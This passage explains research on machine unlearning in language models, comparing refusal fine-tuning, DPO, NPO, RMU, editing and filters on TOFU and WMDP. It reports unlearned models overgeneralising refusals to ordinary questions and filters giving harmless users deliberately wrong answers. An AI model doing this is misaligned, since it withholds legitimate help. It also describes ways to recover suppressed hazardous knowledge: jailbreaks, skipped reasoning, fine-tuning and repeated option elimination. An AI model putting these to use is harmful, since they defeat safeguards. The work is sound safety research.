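1. Copy the forget set and replace every answer with "I don't know" or a similar sentence. The question about Carmen Montenegro's genre stays, but the answer no longer mentions historical fiction.
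2. Pair each altered example with a random one from the retain set, which keeps its correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on both in the ordinary way.

If $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the altered forget set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(w) = L(S_F^{\text{idk}}, w) + L(S_R, w).$$

The first term makes "I don't know" more likely after a forget-set question, and the second is the same retain term as in gradient difference. Training minimizes both terms, so the loss cannot grow without limit as it can in gradient ascent.

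However, neither term directly lowers the probability of the old answer. The old answer becomes less likely only because "I don't know" becomes more likely, and this trade-off occurs mainly at the first word of the reply. The new examples don't show how to continue a reply that already begins "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", so the model may well still continue with "Historical Fiction".

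### Preferring ignorance to the truth

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can penalize the old answer as well. Developers normally use it to train a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For unlearning, "I don't know" is the preferred answer and the true answer is the rejected one. Let $P_w$ be the probabilities of the model in training and $P_0$ those of a frozen copy from before unlearning. For a question $q$ with true answer $a$, the loss is

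$$L_{\text{DPO}}(w) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_w(a_{\text{idk}}\mid q)}{P_0(a_{\text{idk}}\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{P_w(a\mid q)}{P_0(a\mid q)}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often about 0.1. Each fraction measures how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. Both start at 1, so $\sigma$ starts at 0.5. If "I don't know" becomes 100 times more likely and the true answer 100 times less likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the value in the brackets of $\sigma$ is 0.92 and $\sigma$ rises to 0.72. The loss falls as this gap widens.

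Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) by deleting the preferred answer from this formula. Write $r$ for the remaining fraction, $P_w(a\mid q)/P_0(a\mid q)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \log(1 + e^{\beta \log r})$, what is left is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(w) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss falls as the true answer becomes less likely, but it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.18 once the true answer is ten billion times less likely, which happens quickly for a sentence of thirty tokens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance of the parameters from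 their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

"I don't know" fine-tuning teaches the model to say this phrase. DPO teaches it to prefer the phrase to the true answer, and NPO teaches it to avoid the true answer without specifying a replacement. Researchers usually add the retain term to all three.

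### Scores on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared these losses on Llama-2-7B and plotted each method at the point in training where its forget quality peaked. Several methods passed the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget two authors, but only versions of NPO passed with ten. At 20 authors, NPO with a retain term passed and kept most of the model's utility, while every baseline failed, including plain "I don't know" fine-tuning and DPO. With a heavier retain term, NPO also passed when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

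Much of the specialized loss's apparent advantage disappears with better tuning. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, searched over settings for every method on the same model. The last column gives the share of answers on the forget set that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question.

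| Method | 2 authors: forget quality | utility | 10 authors: forget quality | utility | 20 authors: forget quality | utility | Sensible answers, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.00005 | 0.56 | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
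| DPO with invented answers | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Utility before unlearning was 0.62. DPO with "I don't know" now passes at all three sizes, with somewhat lower utility than NPO on the two larger ones. Both teams used the same model and benchmark and essentially the same loss, so tuning is the most likely explanation for the difference. NPO's 0.68 and DPO's 0.37 both mean only that the test found no significant difference from the retrained model, so the higher score is not evidence of better forgetting. Mekala and colleagues chose the settings partly by forget quality, which requires a retrained model that a real developer would not have.

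NPO and DPO both do poorly in the last column. NPO gives the model no guidance on what to say instead of the truth, so the model often produces nonsense. Models trained using DPO with "I don't know" sometimes altered the names in the question. Mekala and colleagues attribute the altered names to the fixed refusal, which they say is so unlike the model's usual answers that learning it requires larger changes to the weights.

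Mekala and colleagues' own method, alternate preference optimization, replaces "I don't know" with five plausible false answers that the model writes for each question. A model that has forgotten Montenegro's genre might then say "Romance", much as a retrained model would. With 20 authors, forget quality was 0.74 using five false answers per question but only 0.06 using one, probably because the model memorizes a single false answer as a new fact. However, the method teaches the model to make false statements. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out answers the model is unsure of, and they leave open whether an unlearned model should guess or say it doesn't know.

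Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented answers, with no penalty on the true ones, produced mostly sensible answers, but forget quality with 20 authors was about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, a complete failure. Training a new answer over an old one changed the model's output without removing its preference for the true answer.

### Failing the test while revealing nothing

Maini and colleagues asked how to tell whether a model has forgotten a person if it always declines to discuss them. Their truth ratio addresses this by using only the model's probabilities, not its replies, so a model can refuse every question and still fail.

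In the Montenegro example, the correct paraphrase had a length-corrected probability of 0.40 before unlearning and the wrong answers averaged 0.10, a ratio of 0.25. All of these answers begin with "Carmen". Suppose the model learns to start with "I" instead, which makes "Carmen" 1,000 times less likely as the first word, and nothing else changes. For answers of eight tokens, the length correction takes the eighth root, so every length-corrected probability is multiplied by 0.42. The correct answer drops to 0.17 and the wrong ones to 0.042, and the ratio stays at 0.25. The model no longer gives Montenegro's genre, but its measured preference for the correct answer is unchanged.

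Results from Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, fit this explanation. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to answer "I don't know" to questions about 20 authors. Word overlap with the true answers fell from 0.908 to 0.028, but the average truth ratio only rose from 0.508 to 0.530, compared with 0.669 for the retrained model. Similarly, the truth ratio for the newer Qwen3-8B rose from 0.378 to 0.406, compared with 0.537 for the retrained model. DPO does penalize the true answer, so it could have moved the ratio further, as it apparently did in the better-tuned runs by Mekala and colleagues.

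Like the filters, this training loses points on any test that rewards similarity to the retrained model's answers. The retrained Llama model's guesses have an overlap of 0.381 with the true answers, so Lu and colleagues count an overlap of 0.028 as a large error.

The unchanged truth ratio is evidence that the knowledge is still in the model's weights, which matters a great deal if someone can download the weights. The low word overlap only shows that the model declines instead of guessing, which most developers would be happy with.

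### Ignorance that spreads

A more practical problem is that the model may start refusing questions it should answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on "I don't know", with or without DPO, tended to give that reply even to commonsense questions.

A model trained this way can easily learn to say "I don't know" to anything that looks like a question about an author. The forget set has hundreds of different questions with nearly the same answer, so this shortcut reduces the loss almost as well as learning which authors are forbidden. Only the retain term penalizes the shortcut, and only on the retain examples the developer includes.

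How much ignorance training harms a model's answers to other questions depends on the training and the test. In the Llama experiment by Lu and colleagues, it lowered word overlap on the remaining fictitious authors from 0.901 to only 0.804, while gradient difference lowered it to 0.601 and NPO to 0.318.

Questions about real people gave far worse results. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, collected 260 questions about public figures that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had memorized answers to, and used a random half as the forget set. Training on flat refusals cut accuracy on the other half from 79% to 39%, and from 78% to 6% on a second reasoning model, based on Qwen3-8B. This is a hard test because the random split puts the same kind of question in both halves, but a real deletion request would also concern one person among many similar ones.

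### Eight methods in one framework

The results so far come from teams that used different settings and measures. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods in one framework, scoring them on TOFU with ten metrics and the small model Llama-3.2-1B. They allotted each method 27 tuning trials, but the settings they list for the two simplest methods, gradient difference and "I don't know" fine-tuning, give only 20 combinations.

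They grouped the metrics into three scores. The forgetting score is high if the true answers are hard to extract. The privacy score is high if the model resembles the retrained one under membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. The third score measures utility, including the fluency of answers about forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three, and an appendix gives a second version that leaves out privacy.

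| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DPO with invented answers | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
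| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model and corrects for answer length. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token.

The ranking depends heavily on whether the metric includes privacy. Gradient difference ranks last with privacy included and first without it. Without privacy, DPO with "I don't know" rises from seventh to third, just ahead of NPO. Plain "I don't know" fine-tuning does badly in both versions because its forgetting score is only 0.08. Several of the forgetting metrics give the model the beginning of the true answer and check whether it can continue, and this training changes little beyond the first words of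 a reply.

Without privacy, the overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. The retrained model scores 0.31 on forgetting, because some answers are easy to guess, and 0.99 on utility, which gives 0.47. The appendix prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the version with privacy. At 0.47, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight methods, even though it never saw the forget set.

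The ranking with privacy depends on settings that Dorna and colleagues chose by forgetting and utility alone, since a real developer would have no retrained model with which to measure privacy. This favors settings that forget too much, which lowers the methods' privacy scores. NPO and both forms of DPO might have done much better with milder settings. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that how settings are chosen can change the ranking considerably, and they don't claim to have found the right way to choose them.

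### Ignorance in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, so they can reveal a fact in the steps and then decline to state it. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, had GPT-4o write reasoning for every TOFU question and fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result. They then tried three kinds of ignorance training, all with the simple two-term loss:

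- **Answer only:** the final answer becomes "I don't know", and the loss ignores the reasoning.
- **Flat refusal:** "I don't know" replaces both the reasoning and the answer.
- **Reasoned ignorance:** the model learns reasoning that considers the question, becomes uncertain and ends without an answer.

The first three scores in the table are for two forgotten authors, and the averages combine utility with the two forgetting scores.

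| Training | Utility | Answer forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Average, 2 authors | Average, 10 authors | Average, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.679 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.5597 | 0.4737 | 0.3292 |
| Flat refusal | 0.695 | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.4818 | 0.4210 | 0.3860 |
| Reasoned ignorance | 0.604 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.6045 | 0.4758 | 0.4002 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.461 | 0.5785 | 0.4718 | 0.4572 |

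Reasoned ignorance has the best average for two authors, is practically level with the best gradient-based method for ten, and scores below it for 20. But these averages can hide a failure to forget. The answer-only average of 0.5597 combines excellent forgetting in the answer with almost none in the reasoning, where a user could still read the fact.

Skipping the reasoning can also bring answers back. Yoon and colleagues forced the models to start with an empty reasoning section or with one short sentence about not needing to think. After a few passes of flat-refusal training, under normal use, the model seemed to have forgotten everything, but it still gave many of the answers when it skipped the reasoning.

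The numbers in the table have a more basic weakness, because Li, Chen and Ding found that the fine-tuned model released with R-TOFU had collapsed before any unlearning. It solved none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 62% for the original DeepSeek model, and scored 24% on a general knowledge exam where guessing would get 25%. They trained a replacement that solved 62% of the problems, then repeated the comparison with it.

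Flat refusal made the sound model forget far more than the other two methods did, but it also damaged the model far more. With two authors to forget, both of its forgetting scores were above 0.9, but utility fell from 0.72 to 0.21, compared with 0.54 for answer-only training and 0.49 for reasoned ignorance. Under R-TOFU's averaging, flat refusal would now rank first with 0.68, ahead of reasoned ignorance at 0.60 and answer-only training at 0.57, even though it left the least useful model of the three.

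All three kinds of training also reduced the GSM8K score to zero. Li, Chen and Ding blame the fixed refusals for destabilizing training, but NPO had the same effect without teaching any refusals, so the refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

CiPO, their own method, resembles DPO with invented answers. The model generates a false answer and reasoning that leads to it, then learns over several rounds to prefer these to its current output. When the model had to forget two authors, utility was 0.67 and the GSM8K score was 56%. Both forgetting scores were about 0.55, so reasoned ignorance still hid more. On the questions about public figures, the first model answered 81% of the retained half correctly, slightly more than before unlearning. But it had learned to state falsehoods about real people, which may be worse than refusing.

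### Writing refusals with editing methods

A refusal can also be the target of an edit. An editing method that can change a model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" should be able to change it to "I don't know", and editing methods are meant to leave unrelated facts alone. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five editing methods and four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO with "I don't know", and a version of gradient ascent designed to keep the model's predictions on the retain set unchanged.

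The experiments used real facts that the models had learned in pretraining, with 40 to forget, and invented sales and employment contracts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, with 20 questions to forget. The best editing methods were AlphaEdit, which limits each change so that it disturbs other stored facts as little as possible, and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory. The table gives word overlap with the true answers, first on the forget set, where lower is better, and then on the retain set, where higher is better.

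| Method | Real facts, Llama-2-7B | Real facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama-2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |

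Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge. On Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit and WISE beat every unlearning method on the real facts. AlphaEdit also held up best when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Its overlap on the forget set rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while DPO's rose from 0.36 to 0.52. But if a method's score is its overlap on the retain set minus its overlap on the forget set, editing methods lead in only one of the four combinations of model and knowledge type. Gradient difference wins on Mistral for both kinds of knowledge, and DPO wins on the contracts with Llama. Gradient difference had an advantage, though, because it trains on the retain set, which the editing methods had no access to.

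Low overlap didn't always mean that the model had refused. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago", while the one edited with WISE said it didn't know. Li and colleagues then had the model write a tailored refusal for each question before editing, such as an apology that mentions the book. Twenty people rated the new refusals from both editors as better matched to the questions. The change also made AlphaEdit more robust to rephrasing.

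The older editors ROME and MEMIT initially left the model with almost no correct answers on either set, because so many separate edits changed the weights too much. Since every forget-set question can have the same answer, Li and colleagues joined the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal. This reduced 80 edits to 16, and both editors then performed about as well as AlphaEdit and slightly better than gradient difference. Grouping works only for refusals, because ordinary edits need a different answer for each fact.

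## Instructions and filters on hazardous knowledge

The third benchmark Thaker and colleagues tried covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A developer has no list of names to search for here and has to suppress part of a field while keeping the rest.

### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, 3,668 multiple-choice questions covering biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

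The benchmark's questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge, such as earlier steps, neighboring topics and single components of an attack, because publishing truly dangerous questions would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private check. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a good proxy for the more sensitive ones, at least in biology. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, though a model may score high and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

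Li and colleagues measure what a model retains with MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Four of its subjects are close to the hazardous ones: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. They also use MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations.

In the standard scoring for WMDP and MMLU, the evaluator compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the highest as its choice. Because the model doesn't write an answer, one that would have refused still gets credit when the correct letter scores highest. This is presumably why the instructions tested on WMDP ask for wrong answers instead of refusals.

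### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is Li and colleagues' own method. It changes the weights, but its loss depends on the model's activations instead of its answers. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a token and passes to the next layer. RMU disrupts these lists for hazardous text and tries to preserve them for ordinary text:

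1. Collect a forget set and a retain set. The forget set has research papers behind the biology questions and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, while the retain set has Wikipedia text. The method never uses the WMDP questions themselves.
2. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed.
3. Run the texts through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original, and record the activations at one chosen layer.
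4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce the loss.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in S_F}\,\lVert h_w(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in S_R}\,\lVert h_w(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_w(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ in the model in training, $h_0(t)$ is the one in the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text toward the same point, $c\,u$. The second penalizes any change on ordinary text.

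For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200. If the original activations have norms much smaller than 6.5, the first term starts near $6.5^2 \approx 42$. On ordinary text, a squared shift of 0.035 adds as much to the loss, since $1{,}200 \times 0.035 = 42$. Training can therefore move the activations far on hazardous text but hardly at all on ordinary text.

The direction of $u$ seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method pushed activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that it worked by increasing the activations' norm, which makes them hard for later layers to process. Replacing the novice direction with a random one gave the same performance.

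### One instruction and one filter on Zephyr-7B

Thaker and colleagues put this sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." They also wanted a filter, but their output filter from TOFU would not work here because the output is a single letter, which doesn't show whether the question is about hazardous knowledge.

One baseline uses Llama-2-7B to filter questions before Zephyr-7B answers them. Llama first checks whether a question contains topics such as biology and computer science. If it doesn't, Zephyr gets the question unchanged, which keeps the filter from blocking questions about history or law. If it does, Llama checks whether the question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. Zephyr answers suitable questions normally and gets the others with the instruction "Give a random incorrect answer". The filter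 only determines when to add this instruction, so the method still relies on Zephyr to follow it.

All results in the table are percentages except MT-Bench. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the rest. Thaker and colleagues took the figures for RMU and SSD from Li and colleagues. SSD, or selective synaptic dampening, shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

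| Test | Original | SSD | RMU | Instruction | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 50.2 | 31.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 46.5 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
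| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 5.48 | 7.10 | 6.81 | 6.48 |

The instruction did badly, lowering the hazardous biology score by 15.0 points, less than half of RMU's 32.5. It also lowered the general exam score by 12.0 points, more than it lowered the scores for hazardous cybersecurity (4.2) or chemistry (6.8). The college computer science score fell by 17 points, while the score for computer security, which is closer to the target, rose by one. The instruction seems to have impaired the model generally more than it suppressed dangerous answers. Thaker and colleagues say it may not be a realistic way to compete with unlearning, though they value it as a quick check.

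The filter avoided most of this damage. It lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points, close to RMU's 1.0, and preserved neighboring subjects much better. The virology score fell by only 4.2 points with the filter, while RMU reduced it to about the level of guessing. But the filter left the hazardous biology score at 47.5, so RMU was still far better at suppressing hazardous knowledge. The filter also had a worse MT-Bench score than the instruction, possibly because Llama flagged some harmless requests and Zephyr then answered them incorrectly on purpose.

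Thaker and colleagues also report that the filter did 10 points better than RMU on chemistry, but this comparison is misleading because Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity. They left chemistry out because they were unsure that the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the harm to general ability, and the chemistry score was 45.8 both before and after RMU.

Thaker and colleagues attribute the filter's success to the difference between expert and non-expert questions, which is roughly what separates WMDP from MMLU. A filter that blocks anything too advanced for a college exam would also block a vaccine researcher's questions. Li and colleagues suggest giving the original model to vetted users, such as virologists and security professionals, and the unlearned model to everyone else. A filter would make this easier, because the operator could run a single model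 and turn the filter off for vetted users.

### Another wording and larger models

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* tested a different instruction, which tells the model that it "knows absolutely nothing about" a subject such as biology, that its responses on anything related must be incorrect, and that it can answer everything else correctly.

On Zephyr-7B, this wording had almost no effect. The hazardous biology score fell by 1.0 point, compared with 15.0 in Thaker and colleagues' experiment, and MMLU fell by 1.1, compared with 12.0. The two papers' scores for the unmodified model differ by less than a point on both tests, so the wording is the most likely explanation for the gap. A researcher who tried only one of the instructions would conclude either that prompting does nothing or that it works somewhat but does a lot of damage.

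The same instruction had a large effect on bigger models. Each table cell shows accuracy on hazardous biology, then on MMLU. ECO is the paper's own method.

| Model | Original | Instruction | RMU | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 / 58.9 | 63.2 / 57.8 | 29.7 / 57.5 | 24.7 / 58.9 |
| Yi-34B | 76.2 / 72.8 | 43.0 / 61.0 | 31.0 / 71.0 | 25.9 / 72.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 71.6 / 67.7 | 46.4 / 61.9 | 32.0 / 66.1 | 25.0 / 67.7 |
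| Mixtral-8x22B (141B) | 77.3 / 73.9 | 56.4 / 69.8 | not reported | 26.7 / 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | 76.5 / 74.7 | 54.4 / 71.2 | not reported | 23.2 / 74.7 |

Yi-34B lost 33.2 points on hazardous biology, far more than Zephyr, but it also lost 11.8 on MMLU. The two largest models lost less on biology than Yi-34B, so size alone doesn't make the instruction stronger. But the instruction may be more precise in larger models. For each point lost on MMLU, Yi-34B lost 2.8 points on hazardous biology, Mixtral-8x7B lost 4.3, Mixtral-8x22B lost 5.1 and DeepSeek-V2 lost 6.3. This is only weak evidence for a trend, because the models differ in much more than size. Part of the MMLU loss may also come from following the instruction, which forbids correct answers on anything related to biology, since MMLU includes biology questions.

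The instruction worked less well on cybersecurity. It lowered DeepSeek-V2's score by only 2.6 points, and Zephyr's score rose by 0.9. Many of these questions ask what a piece of code or a network packet does, so a model may not recognize them as part of the forbidden subject. The starting figure in Yi-34B's reported drop from 56.9 to 47.2 is probably a mistake, since it is identical to the model's chemistry score and Li and colleagues measured 49.7.

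In a related test, Zephyr received the same instruction for ordinary school and university subjects. When it was told to know nothing about economics, its economics score rose from 58.1 to 61.5, and its score in econometrics, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 47.4 to 43.0. RMU reduced the economics score to 27.3, while the econometrics score fell less, to 41.2.

RMU therefore beat the instruction on both measures wherever the instruction had a substantial effect and the paper reports both methods. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, and some newer work on WMDP still uses Zephyr-7B. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, reran a prompting baseline on that model. Scores fell by 9.8 points on hazardous biology and 10.3 on MMLU, so the prompt again showed no sign of targeting hazardous knowledge. *Inference-Time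 Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (May 2026) also used Zephyr-7B, with a method that redirects activations when a query resembles the forget set. The method lowered the hazardous cybersecurity score to 26.5 and MMLU by less than a point, slightly better than RMU on both, but the WMDP comparison has no prompting baseline. Results on Zephyr-7B are a poor guide to how well current models would follow such an instruction.

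### Corrupting the question

Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO) uses a small classifier, as a filter would, to decide whether a question concerns the forbidden topic. If so, the system corrupts the question's embeddings before the model processes them, instead of asking the model to pretend not to know the answer. The model answers all other questions as usual.

Models represent each token of a prompt as a list of numbers called an embedding. ECO adds random noise to the first number in each list and leaves the others alone. A single value, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the noise. To choose it, the researchers define $d(\sigma)$ as the gap between the system's score at that strength and the score they want, which for multiple-choice questions is 25%. They then try a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength, and move in the direction that reduces the gap:

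$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k + \mu) - d(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $\sigma_k = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 50$. If accuracy is 35% at strength 11 and 39% at strength 9, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.14. The fraction is then $-0.02$, and the new strength is $10 + 50 \times 0.02 = 11$. This only requires running the model, so it avoids computing gradients through billions of weights. The researchers tuned $\sigma$ once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, and used the same value for all the other models.

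ECO lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to close to 25% on all five models without lowering their MMLU scores (see table). Accuracy on chemistry and cybersecurity questions also fell to between 23% and 27%.

Like a guardrail, ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged, but like unlearning, it aims to produce the output of a model that never saw the forbidden material. With an accurate classifier, the operator could return a fixed refusal, but ECO does not do this because a model retrained without that material would be very unlikely to give one.

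ECO depends on its classifier. In the standard format, each question begins with a line that names the subject, and Thaker and colleagues noticed that the first classifier relied on this line instead of the question. The ECO researchers removed the line, generated 3,000 new training problems and trained a new classifier. After further training on altered prompts, it missed 1% of rephrased hazardous questions and 3.5% of those surrounded by jailbreak-like text. Coverage still depends on the training examples. A version trained on 100 questions each for biology and cybersecurity but only two for chemistry missed about 27% of the hazardous test questions at its tuned threshold.

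### Wrong answers and missing knowledge

A model without relevant knowledge would get 25% accuracy by guessing, so researchers treat that score as the target. But a model that has the knowledge can get the same score if it answers incorrectly when told to.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$, so Zephyr's 63.7% on hazardous biology corresponds to $k \approx 0.52$. Now suppose that an instruction makes it give a wrong answer to a share $p$ of the questions it knows, while its guesses remain as good as before. Its accuracy becomes

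$$k(1-p) + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

With perfect obedience, Zephyr would score about 12%, well below chance. It would score exactly 25% if $p = 0.75$, for any $k$ above zero. A prompted model that scores 25%, the supposed ideal, could therefore still correctly answer a quarter of the dangerous questions it knows. On the same assumptions, the filter's score of 47.5% implies that it caused wrong answers to about 31% of the questions Zephyr knew.

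Accuracy can also fall because the model no longer functions. To test for this, Kim and colleagues had the model write its answer, then recorded whether the answer was one of the options and whether it was correct.

| Method on Zephyr-7B | Biology: correct | Biology: valid option | MMLU: correct | MMLU: valid option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 97.3% | 54.6% | 96.4% |
| Instruction | 52.6% | 94.5% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
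| RMU | 1.9% | 7.5% | 50.4% | 91.8% |
| ECO | 0.9% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| CURE | 0.1% | 97.4% | 54.5% | 96.4% |

Models rarely gave a valid answer to a hazardous question under RMU or ECO. The standard scoring doesn't show this because it always picks one of the four letters, even if the model would have written something else. About a quarter of the few valid answers under RMU were correct, as expected from guessing. But a model never trained on virology could still read the question and choose an option. By this test, neither method makes a model behave much like one that lacks the knowledge, although both keep the answer from the user.

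CURE, Kim and colleagues' method, fails to imitate ignorance in the opposite way. The original model drafts an answer, the system looks up related items in a store of forbidden knowledge, and a small trained add-on rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. The system almost always named a valid option, but was correct on only about one of the 1,273 biology questions. An ignorant model would have guessed more than 300 correctly, so the system must be using information about the right answers to avoid them. A user who knew this could remove the option the system chose and ask again. If the system kept avoiding the correct answer, only that answer would remain after three rounds.

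Researchers have to look beyond a model's chosen answer to find out whether knowledge is missing. The 2026 paper on activation redirection did this on TOFU, using the same gate to detect forbidden questions and then either adding a refusal instruction or redirecting the activations. On a measure of how unlikely the true answers had become, where higher means more forgetting, the instruction scored 0.13 and redirection scored 0.68, with the same utility. Redirection leaves the weights unchanged, so even its higher score shows only suppression.

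Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in RMU models by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. In a test on just two prompts, an automated jailbreak also failed to extract an answer from the unlearned Yi-34B after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original in fewer than 50. However, fine-tuning an unlearned Mistral-7B model on the hacking texts restored its cybersecurity score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

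## Refusal training against unlearning on hazardous knowledge

The standard way to keep a model from sharing dangerous knowledge is to train it to refuse. Unlearning is supposed to be safer because it should remove the knowledge that refusal training only hides. If so, a model unlearned with RMU should differ in some useful way from one trained to refuse the same questions.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared refusal training with unlearning of hazardous knowledge on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used the publicly released RMU model and trained two more, an unlearned model using NPO plus a retain term and a refusal-trained model using DPO.

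### Building the refusal baseline

Companies usually train a model to refuse every sort of harmful request. Łucki and colleagues trained theirs to refuse only on WMDP's topics, so that it had the same task as the unlearned models. DPO needs questions with a preferred and a rejected answer, but WMDP's training material consists of documents, so they had to create the questions first:

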